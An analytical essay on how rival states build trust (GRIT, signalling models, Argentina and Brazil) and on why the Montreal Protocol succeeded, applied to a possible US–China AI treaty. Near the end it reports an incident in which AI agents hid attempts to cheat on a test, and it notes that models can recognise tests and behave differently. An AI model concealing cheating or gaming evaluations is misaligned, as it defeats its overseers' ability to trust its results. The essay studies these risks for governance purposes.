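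In a simple example with invented payoffs, a peaceful state gets 4 if both sides cooperate, 3 if it exploits a cooperating rival, 1 if both compete and 0 if its rival exploits it. The state expects a peaceful rival to cooperate and a hostile one to compete. If it puts the chance that its rival is peaceful at *p*, it can expect an average of 4*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from competing. It should cooperate only if *p* is above 0.5.

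Suppose *p*, the probability the state assigns to its rival being peaceful, starts at 0.3. The state competes, as would another peaceful state with the same doubts. Now the rival makes a gesture that any peaceful state would make. If hostile states copy the gesture a quarter of the time, *p* rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 0.63, and the state switches to cooperation. If hostile states copy it nine times in ten, *p* rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 0.32, and the state keeps competing.

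Whether a hostile state copies the gesture depends on how much it must give up to make it and how much it would gain from being trusted. Assume that the gesture would certainly win the other side's cooperation. A peaceful sender would then move from mutual competition to mutual cooperation, a gain of 3 points. A hostile sender would exploit its rival's trust and move from 1 point to 3, a gain of 2. If the gesture means giving up 2.5 points, it is worth making for the peaceful state but not for the hostile one. If it means giving up less than 2, both will make it, and if more than 3, neither will.

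Some gestures also require a hostile state to give up more than a peaceful one would. Soviet tank divisions in East Germany were far more useful to a government planning an invasion than to one that feared being invaded. Khrushchev's troop cuts, by contrast, freed workers for farms and factories and left his missiles in place, so a hostile government could easily have made the same cuts.

Reassurance fails in this example if a hostile state values victory at 10 points instead of 3. That state gains 9 by winning its rival's trust and then cheating, so any gesture worth making for a peaceful state is also worth making for a hostile one. Bidgood cites a related objection to GRIT by the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler: nothing in the scheme ensures that a rival who has kept its word on small matters will do so when the stakes are higher and there is more to gain by cheating.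 Both points apply to AI if the winner of the race takes everything, in which case reassurance would have to come from gestures that are especially damaging to a state planning to cheat.

### Evidence from laboratories and diplomatic records

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found that signals shifted players' behaviour in the predicted directions.

From the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT itself by having volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a programmed opponent. They generally cooperated more when the opponent announced a wish to cooperate and kept its word than when it silently played tit-for-tat. But *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes a 1971 experiment by an investigator named Wilson, in which pairs of male students faced one of four strategies. Tit-for-tat produced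 the most cooperation, followed by a harsher version, and then by two forgiving versions that stopped retaliating after two or three rounds. The results may differ because GRIT requires the initiator to explain itself, while Wilson's forgiving strategies included no explanation.

Forgiveness is more useful when states make mistakes. Two states playing strict tit-for-tat can fall into endless retaliation after one misread signal. In computer tournaments by Wu and Axelrod (1995), in which players made the wrong move 1% of the time, the best strategy was a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes did not retaliate against a defection. Real governments misread each other far more than 1% of the time. Axelrod and Keohane blamed the collapse of détente in the 1970s partly on each superpower's belief that the other was exploiting its restraint.

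Diplomatic records are a better guide to how states behave than the behaviour of students or computer programs. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used statistical series of events to study four decades of dealings among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. All three governments tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, and none became more cooperative after hostile treatment. Each also tended to repeat its own past behaviour. In later work on the United States and China, Goldstein found that governments return less than they receive. Rajmaira and Ward studied the same three countries and found no short-term reciprocity. They found that a state's actions depended mostly on how it had treated its rival before.

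If habit is that strong, the other side's bureaucracy will probably not respond to a single gesture, which supports Osgood's advice to keep making them. Bunn and Holloway report that statistical studies found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat for this reason. Yet in their own history of superpower restraint, nearly all the successes between 1957 and 1972 came from conditional offers, which leaders can defend at home more easily than unilateral concessions. Bunn and Holloway also believe that secret talks preceded every successful offer in the 1960s after the Cuban crisis.

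Goldstein and Freeman concluded that cooperation among the three powers had advanced too far for them to return to major hostility. That forecast has held up poorly, so states can evidently lose habits of cooperation.

### Kupchan's four phases

GRIT is a theory of how a thaw begins. In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), the political scientist Charles Kupchan described the whole path to reconciliation in four phases. The reconciliation between Britain and the United States around 1900 illustrates them.

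- **Unilateral accommodation.** A state with more threats than it can handle makes a concession to one of its rivals. In 1896 Britain, under pressure in several parts of the world, accepted Washington's demand for arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana.
- **Reciprocal restraint.** The two sides trade concessions and come to expect them. Britain agreed in 1901 that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America, and the two governments settled the Alaskan border in 1903.
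- **Societal integration.** Trade, travel and contact between officials grow, and more people on both sides have something to lose from a quarrel.
- **New narratives.** Politicians and newspapers start to describe the old enemy as a friend, until war between the two seems unthinkable.

Kupchan argued that diplomacy starts a reconciliation and trade deepens it later. The history of the United States and China gives this some support, since decades of booming trade did not prevent their present rivalry. He did not think both states had to be democracies, but he did think similar social orders and cultures help a great deal. By that standard, Washington and Beijing are poor candidates for reconciliation. But an AI agreement might need only Kupchan's second phase, reciprocal restraint, which the United States and the Soviet Union managed for years at a time.

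### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are the clearest case of rivals moving from gestures to joint inspection. In the 1970s, both had military governments and were competing for leadership in South America. Both stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and secretly built plants to make enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

In 1979 Argentina and Brazil settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River. The next May, President João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Buenos Aires in more than forty years, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Before Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, its ruling general told Figueiredo. Brazil gave Argentina similar advance notice in 1987.

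Civilian presidents took office in Argentina (Raúl Alfonsín, December 1983) and Brazil (José Sarney, March 1985). In November 1985 they declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful and set up a joint working group. Alfonsín showed Sarney round Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant in 1987, and Sarney opened a Brazilian plant to him the following year. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the Brazilian air force had dug for a nuclear test.

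In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors from each country check the other's sites. A further agreement in December brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

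The generals began the process, so the first steps did not require civilian rule. But the visits to secret plants and the inspections came only under civilian leaders, who had their own reason to want them because a promise to a neighbour helped them bring their armed forces' nuclear projects under control.

Argentina and Brazil were an easier case than the United States and China in several ways. They had not fought each other since 1852, neither had nuclear weapons to give up, and both resented the American-led restrictions on nuclear exports. Still, they took eleven years to get from their first agreement to joint inspectors, and each side saw the other's most sensitive nuclear plants before it accepted a duty to open its own.

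### Common threats and new governments

In almost all of these cases, something had changed before the first gesture. Britain needed fewer enemies as German power grew. Gorbachev was a new leader with a failing economy. The United States and China, enemies in the 1950s, came together in the early 1970s because both feared the Soviet Union. Even in 1963, when Kennedy and Khrushchev were both still in office, the Cuban crisis had changed what they feared most.

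This is a strong objection to GRIT as a general method, because gestures may succeed mainly when leaders already want an agreement. It is a weaker objection to making gestures at all. Gorbachev wanted better relations, but Western governments had no reason to believe him until the tank withdrawals gave them one.

*Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, a Toda Peace Institute brief (Freeman, 2025), lists Cold War conditions that Washington and Beijing lack. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the public in both countries, and both governments saw Mao's China as a danger.

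### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

Freeman nevertheless thinks rivals can reassure each other if each side begins with steps that are politically easy at home. The table shows some of her suggestions, with her estimates of how politically difficult each would be.

| Cost | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Restate its commitment to a peaceful outcome over Taiwan; make surveillance flights more routine | Show willingness to use military hotlines; seek talks on guidelines for military AI |
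| **Moderate** | Declare that it does not seek regime change | Give more visas to American scholars; let some American journalists return |
| **High** | Seek an agreement on military uses of AI; hold talks on nuclear stability | Reveal more about military plans and advances; hold talks on nuclear stability |

Kydd's reasoning exposes a weakness in starting with the first row. Freeman acknowledges that most of the easier steps require little more than statements by leaders, and a hostile government can make statements too. In the example above, if hostile states copy a gesture nine times in ten, it would take nine such gestures to raise *p* from 0.3 to above one half. Even that assumes a hostile state decides afresh each time whether to copy, whereas one with a settled plan to deceive would make all nine.

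Like Osgood before her, Freeman hopes that easy steps will build momentum for harder ones. Her estimates suggest which steps might be harder. Beijing would give up little by holding talks on military AI, so Washington can learn little about Chinese intentions from an offer to hold them. Beijing could learn more if an American president sought an agreement, because the president would have to confront a Congress that has backed export controls for years.

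She expects Washington to move first, because reassurance often starts with the stronger side and because China has usually preferred to react to American initiatives. She sees Trump's habit of changing course as an obstacle, since it gives Xi reason to doubt that any American step will last.

RAND's *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) has the more modest aim of making a lasting rivalry less dangerous. Its researchers want Washington to reject total victory as a goal and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. They also recommend trusted channels between senior officials, limits on cyber operations, and a declaration that each side accepts the other's nuclear deterrent. The declaration alone would be easy to make. The researchers also want each side to be willing to give up technologies that threaten the other's deterrent, which a government planning a first strike would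 find much harder to accept.

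## Why did the Montreal Protocol succeed?

Most of the countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol did not fear each other, and many on opposite sides were NATO allies. They therefore had little need for hotlines, troop withdrawals or joint inspections, which suit states that fear attack. They disagreed over which chemicals to give up, how quickly, and whose companies would lose money. Every country has since ratified the treaty. According to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

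### From a prediction to a treaty

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safer fluid for refrigerators. By mid-century, manufacturers also used them in air conditioners, foam and aerosol sprays. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, predicted that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Each chlorine atom survives the reaction, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

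Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*, a historical essay, describes how CFC producers paid for counter-research and warned Congress of huge job losses. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would give up CFCs only if scientists around the world agreed on the danger and regulators acted. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden brought in similar bans.

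Diplomats moved more slowly. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened a meeting on ozone in 1977, and experts began to draft a convention in January 1982. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recounts that they settled for a framework convention because they could not agree on limits. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required its members to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require any cuts. The conference that adopted it also passed a resolution to negotiate a protocol with limits.

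In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every southern spring. They had at first suspected a fault in their instruments, according to Third Bit. NASA then found that its satellite had recorded the same losses, but software had flagged the readings as errors.

The ozone hole alarmed the public and gave the talks urgency. But nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it, and the negotiators left it out of their formal discussions. Research aircraft were still taking measurements over Antarctica when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

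| Agreement | What it added |
|---|---|
| **Vienna, March 1985** | Cooperation on research and data, with no limits |
| **Montreal, September 1987** | A 50% cut in CFCs by the late 1990s, and a freeze on halons (used in fire extinguishers) |
| **London, June 1990** | An end to CFCs and most halons by 2000 in developed countries, limits on more chemicals, and a fund for developing countries |
| **Copenhagen, November 1992** | An earlier end to CFCs, in 1996, and limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide |
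| **Kigali, October 2016** | Deep cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases |

### Aerosol bans, factory caps and a five-year plan

The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries formed the core of the Toronto Group, which pushed for strict controls. The European Community, whose large producers in Britain, France and Italy exported much of their output, led the resistance. Japan and the Soviet Union also had producers to protect, and many developing countries did not want to lose chemicals they had barely begun to use.

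In the early talks, each side asked the world to adopt what it had already done at home. The Toronto Group proposed a ban on CFCs in aerosols. The Community proposed a cap on factory capacity like its own, set so far above actual output that European producers could keep increasing production for years. By late 1986, Washington wanted an eventual cut of about 95%, while the Community offered little more than a freeze. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands favoured tougher controls than Britain and France did, which weakened the Community's position. The two sides eventually compromised on a 50% cut.

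The Reagan administration was divided too. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that Americans could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, but Reagan overruled the sceptics.

The Soviet Union's five-year plan for 1986–1990 included new CFC factories, and its delegates said they could not change the plan. The negotiators therefore added a clause that let a country add the output of certain new factories to its 1986 baseline. The factories had to be under construction or contract before 16 September 1987, provided for in the country's laws before 1987, and finished by the end of 1990. The country's consumption also had to stay below 0.5 kg per person. The clause was worded generally but written with the Soviet plan in mind. The Soviet Union signed in December 1987.

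Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, did much of the brokering. He met the most difficult delegates in private, then put forward his own proposals based on what they told him.

### Limits that the parties can tighten

The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Governments can calculate this from factory and customs records, without counting individual products such as spray cans. They weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, with CFC-11 set at 1 and CFC-113 at 0.8. A country that consumed 60 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 would have a weighted total of 60 + 40 = 100. To halve that total, it could first cut whichever chemical was cheaper to replace.

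*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required developed countries to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below it from 1998. It set similar limits on production, but producers could exceed them by up to 15% of the 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries. This gave those countries less reason to build their own factories.

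The protocol's original cuts were too small to save the ozone layer. The treaty was effective because the parties could easily tighten them. If they want faster cuts in a chemical that the treaty already covers, they can adopt an adjustment. The secretariat circulates the proposal six months ahead, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority, which under the 1990 London Amendment must include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

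To control a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Amendments are also much slower to take effect than adjustments. The adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect for all parties the following September, while the London Amendment took more than two years to enter into force.

At least every four years, panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. They present options without advising on policy, and their members do not represent governments or companies. A delegate who wants a slower phase-out therefore has to argue against a published assessment that scientists from their own country may have helped write.

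Countries report their production and trade every year. An Implementation Committee of ten parties reviews the figures and asks any country that has missed a target to explain why. It usually offers help before it threatens penalties, so governments have reason to admit failure early. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. The committee asked for a timetable and regular reports, donors paid to close the factories, and Russia stopped production in 2000.

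### A treaty that was costly to stay out of

A country that stays out of an environmental treaty can enjoy the benefits without paying for them. If enough countries stay out, the members' factories lose business to outsiders and ozone-depleting chemicals keep reaching the atmosphere.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They later banned CFC exports to non-members and imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The treaty also required members to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but they decided that this would be impractical. A non-member could be exempted from the bans if it proved that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

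Jehn, in a blog post that draws on the economist Scott Barrett's work, explains that the incentive to join grew as the main producers signed up, because outsiders could then hardly buy the chemicals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a state gains 2 by staying out, because it can keep using the cheap chemicals, and that each member that bans trade with it reduces that gain by 0.5. With *n* members, staying out is worth 2 − 0.5*n* compared with joining. An outsider gains 1 if there are two members, breaks even if there are four and loses 3 if there are ten, so joining is better once there are more than four members.

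The difficulty is getting more than four states to join. A state that joins alone pays the full cost and has nobody to help it put pressure on outsiders. But if six states join together, any one that left would face bans from the other five and be 0.5 worse off. If the treaty takes effect only when six states have ratified it, each can ratify without risking being the only one to make cuts.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. It met that threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, so no party had to make cuts until the countries responsible for most of the consumption had joined.

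Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay the cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out, because rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and the substitutes were expensive. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra cost of switching. For instance, if a CFC-free refrigerator factory cost $1 million more than an ordinary one, the fund could cover the difference. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

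Seven developed and seven developing countries run the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, and any decision needs a majority of each group. By November 2023 donors had contributed $5 billion, according to the Stimson Center.

### Four explanations

#### American costs and benefits

The treaty was a bargain for the United States. Scott Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both cite 1988 estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The table gives these estimates in billions of 1985 dollars.

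| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All parties carry out the Protocol** | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| **The US makes the same cuts alone** | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths up to 2165, so the totals depend heavily on how the agency valued lives in the distant future. But the benefits of acting alone could be sixty times smaller and still exceed the cost. On these figures, the United States gained by restricting ozone-depleting chemicals whatever other countries did, though it gained far more if they restricted them too. It therefore faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance problem.

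The agency published the figures after the signing, so they can't have persuaded anyone in Montreal. But the president's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion in 1987, which helps explain why an administration that disliked regulation supported the treaty. It doesn't explain why the Europeans, who also stood to avoid many cancers, still defended their producers.

#### DuPont and the substitutes

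Some writers attribute the protocol's success to commercial self-interest. Jehn writes that the big producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and that DuPont wanted regulation because it was well placed to sell them. According to Third Bit, the treaty came first, and DuPont, which had called alternatives technically impossible for years, announced workable ones shortly after the signing.

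The accounts conflict less than they seem to. DuPont had studied the most promising substitutes in the 1970s and shelved the work around 1980, because the substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. By then environmental groups had gone to court to make the US government regulate CFCs, and American producers preferred a treaty that would also bind their foreign competitors, rather than a US law that would bind only them. In March 1988, days after an international panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

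The substitutes made the treaty affordable, but companies would not have put them on the market without the treaty or something like it. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, so the company could afford to lose them, especially since it would sell the replacements.

#### Trade bans and money

The effect of the trade bans is hard to measure because a threat that persuades everyone to join never has to be carried out. The best evidence comes from large exporters. Taiwan could not join because it is not a UN member, but it followed the limits anyway and so avoided the bans. South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992.

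China and India had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so the bans threatened them less. They refused to join while the treaty offered little money, and joined soon after the fund was set up. Third Bit argues that the fund contributed more to the treaty's success than any other part. That seems right for the large developing countries, but the fund can't explain why the industrial countries joined, since they paid for it.

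#### Learning by trial and error

The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor stress what happened after the signing. In their account, which the International Science Council (2022) summarises, the negotiators started with only a "thin" consensus on how dangerous the problem was. The treaty did not say how industries should give up the chemicals, so companies and local regulators had to find out, and regular reviews spread what they learned.

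The technology panel's committees included engineers from companies that used CFCs as well as those that made them. Electronics firms had considered CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards. Within a few years they found that water-based cleaners worked, and that boards soldered in certain ways needed no cleaning. Discoveries like these gave the parties grounds to bring deadlines forward, which gave other industries more reason to look for substitutes.

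Relying on industry has a weakness, because the people who know most about whether an industry can do without a chemical often work for that industry. Farmers used methyl bromide to sterilise soil, and American growers, including strawberry growers, lobbied to keep it. They won exemptions wherever a ban would cause a "significant market disruption", and this vague wording allowed them to delay the phase-out by several years. Jehn notes that research had already suggested there would be no real disruption, and there was none.

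Sabel and Victor's account is most useful for explaining how quickly the parties went from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. It is less useful for explaining why governments accepted binding limits at all, where the American estimates and the threat of domestic regulation matter more. The trade bans would have been hard to maintain without substitutes, because members would have had to give up refrigeration along with everyone else.

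### The ozone layer today

Computer models suggest that the Montreal Protocol will prevent around 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030, according to the International Science Council. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. In November 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* estimated that the ozone hole would recover later, in the 2070s.

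The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds trapped cold air over Antarctica. The US government's atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), reported that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

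The treaty also has gaps. It exempts CFCs and similar substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that actual emissions contradict those assumptions. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026).

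The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) states that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Money may be harder to find. In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million for the fund's next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is well below both the record $965 million for 2024–2026 and the minimum of $1.23 billion that the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, thought necessary.

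### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

All countries were required to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. No government had reported any production, and leaks from old refrigerators and foam could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 in secret.

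The first measurements showed only that the source was probably in eastern Asia. In July 2018 the EIA reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol combined air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces.

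China disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. Further studies published in 2021 found that by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

The case counts both for and against the treaty's system of checks. The violation did not show up in governments' annual reports, and air sampling took about five years to expose it. But scientists outside China could collect the evidence without anyone's permission, and the violations stopped soon after they published it. Data from the monitoring stations linked roughly half of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, which lies upwind of them. Nobody has established where the rest came from, partly because large areas of the world have no stations nearby.

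A similar puzzle remains over HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals. Atmospheric measurements and reported emissions do not match, according to KT Press.

### Where was the confidence-building?

The Montreal Protocol involved very little confidence-building in the sense of steps that reassure an enemy. American and European negotiators did not need to convince each other that they had no plans to attack. The Soviet Union joined after winning an allowance for its factories. Because CFCs had no military value, the United States did not have to trust Soviet intentions.

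Shared science also helped governments reach agreement. In the early 1980s they relied on separate national studies that gave different answers. NASA, the WMO, UNEP and other agencies then organised a joint assessment by about 150 scientists, which came out in 1986. It gave delegates a common account of the danger to work from when they debated what to do, though it did little to change how they saw each other.

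UNEP also held informal workshops in 1986, before the hard bargaining began. Government officials, scientists and industry representatives discussed costs and possible controls without having to defend a national position. The Stimson Center notes that, for the first time, companies were more than observers.

The value of the framework convention is harder to judge. It gave governments a forum and got them used to sharing data, and Jehn points out that such arrangements were easier to discuss because they carried no commitments. But three years of talks on the convention had produced no limits. The next two years also brought the discovery of the ozone hole, American pressure and DuPont's change of position, any of which might have moved the talks forward without a convention. Governments followed the same sequence for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol in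 1997, but global emissions kept rising.

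## Which parts of the Montreal Protocol could work for AI?

When Tom Dlal praised the Montreal Protocol on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a commenter replied that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem" because a few factories made the chemicals and could easily switch to other chemicals. Another commenter pointed out that only a handful of companies make frontier AI. Both are partly right, because AI shares some of the conditions that helped the ozone negotiators but lacks others.

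### A few producers

The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals. Parts of the AI supply chain are even more concentrated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, reported in July that single companies hold 80% or more of the market at several stages. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia designs them. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. A treaty on training new frontier models would therefore need to bind only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China.

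Concentration helps less once a model exists. A country that wants CFCs needs a factory that keeps making them, but anyone can copy a trained model at almost no cost. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, other people can run the model and strip out its safeguards, even after the company is shut down.

### Evidence of harm

Ozone scientists had one main quantity to measure, and they could do it without DuPont's permission. Chemists could also estimate how much ozone a tonne of each chemical would destroy, so delegates could use a proposed cut to forecast ozone loss. Nobody can similarly convert computing power or an AI system's test score into a probability of catastrophe.

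The closest thing AI has had to the ozone hole is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some concealed their attempts to cheat on a test. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal they did not intend, can pursue that goal, and works in a setting that does not stop it. He said all three conditions had now come together outside a laboratory.

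The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It concluded from the incident that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more seriously in its view, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A sceptic could accept every fact in the brief and conclude only that OpenAI needs better cybersecurity. In 1987, sceptics could likewise doubt that CFCs caused the ozone hole, because nobody had proved it. Aircraft measurements largely settled that question within months, but no single experiment could do the same for AI.

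AI is also harder to measure than ozone because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which it may be too late to act by the time governments have clear evidence. The ozone negotiators signed before the evidence was complete, so AI negotiators need not wait for certainty either, although they would have less evidence than the ozone negotiators had.

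### Expert panels

The UN panel is the closest AI counterpart to the ozone panels. It has 40 members from 37 countries, including two each from the United States and China. They serve three-year terms, independent of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Like the ozone experts, they assess evidence without recommending policy. They can also work quickly. They published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened, while ozone assessments appear every four years.

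The panel includes a finding only if its members broadly agree on it, as co-chair Maria Ressa explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes its reports harder to dismiss, though it could delay warnings that only some members accept. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the September findings in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), so officials in Washington and Beijing can at least base their arguments on the same document.

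The ozone panels report to governments that can vote to tighten existing limits. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, but there are no international limits on frontier AI for the delegates to tighten.

### Do states give up weapons that have no substitute?

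Refrigerators still worked after the CFC phase-out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, along with scientific consensus and help for countries that would bear the costs. Substitutes may matter even more for military technology. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They examine three treaties that look like exceptions:

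- **The Biological Weapons Convention (1972).** Nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and germs could harm the side that used them. The treaty also kept a cheap weapon from poorer states.
- **The Outer Space Treaty (1967).** It banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where the superpowers saw little military use for them. It restricted deployment, which is easier to see and to reverse than development.
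- **The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972).** It limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

Other treaties fit the claim. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, but they kept missiles on aircraft and submarines. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the United States and Russia destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents that other weapons could replace. But both treaties included on-site inspections, which weakens Emery-Xu and colleagues' further claim that major powers have refused invasive monitoring.

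The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder to reconcile with their argument. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, which most admirals considered the decisive weapon at sea. They stopped building most new ones for ten years and capped the size of later ships and their guns. Each country kept a fleet, and several built cruisers instead, which were a partial substitute. But the limits lasted more than a decade, until Japan pulled out.

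The claim is also hard to disprove, because after any successful treaty a historian can find another weapon that served a similar purpose. A substitute doesn't guarantee compliance either. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and still built a secret biological weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes such violations partly to the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of formal verification. The history supports the weaker conclusion that major powers accept limits most readily on weapons they can do without, and may still cheat if nobody verifies their compliance.

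### What could replace frontier AI?

Governments can sign a treaty before substitutes are on sale. In 1986 DuPont was still about five years from marketing its replacements for CFCs. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* describes how companies with patents on new chemicals then gained from the treaty's trade restrictions and subsidies. An AI treaty could create a similar market for safer systems if those systems did enough of what customers want.

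Narrower systems are one candidate. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has more than 3 million users in research, and AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The UN panel notes that task-specific tools are safer and easier to assess in some settings. But they can't do the many small jobs for which nobody builds a special tool, and they can also be dangerous. A small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, some of them known nerve agents (Emery-Xu et al.).

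Less autonomous systems would answer questions but leave people to act on the answers. They would still help with writing, programming and research, and would make an incident like the Hugging Face break-in much less likely. Companies would lose the labour savings from agents that work for hours unsupervised. A restriction on autonomy would also be easy to undo, since a programmer can write software that carries out a model's suggestions and feeds the results back to it.

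A third option is to let companies run existing models (inference) but not train stronger ones. Society would keep the benefits of today's models and give up only future improvements. Chips that can run models but not train them could help enforce this, if engineers can build them. Capabilities would still rise somewhat, because developers already get better results from existing models by giving them more computing time for each answer.

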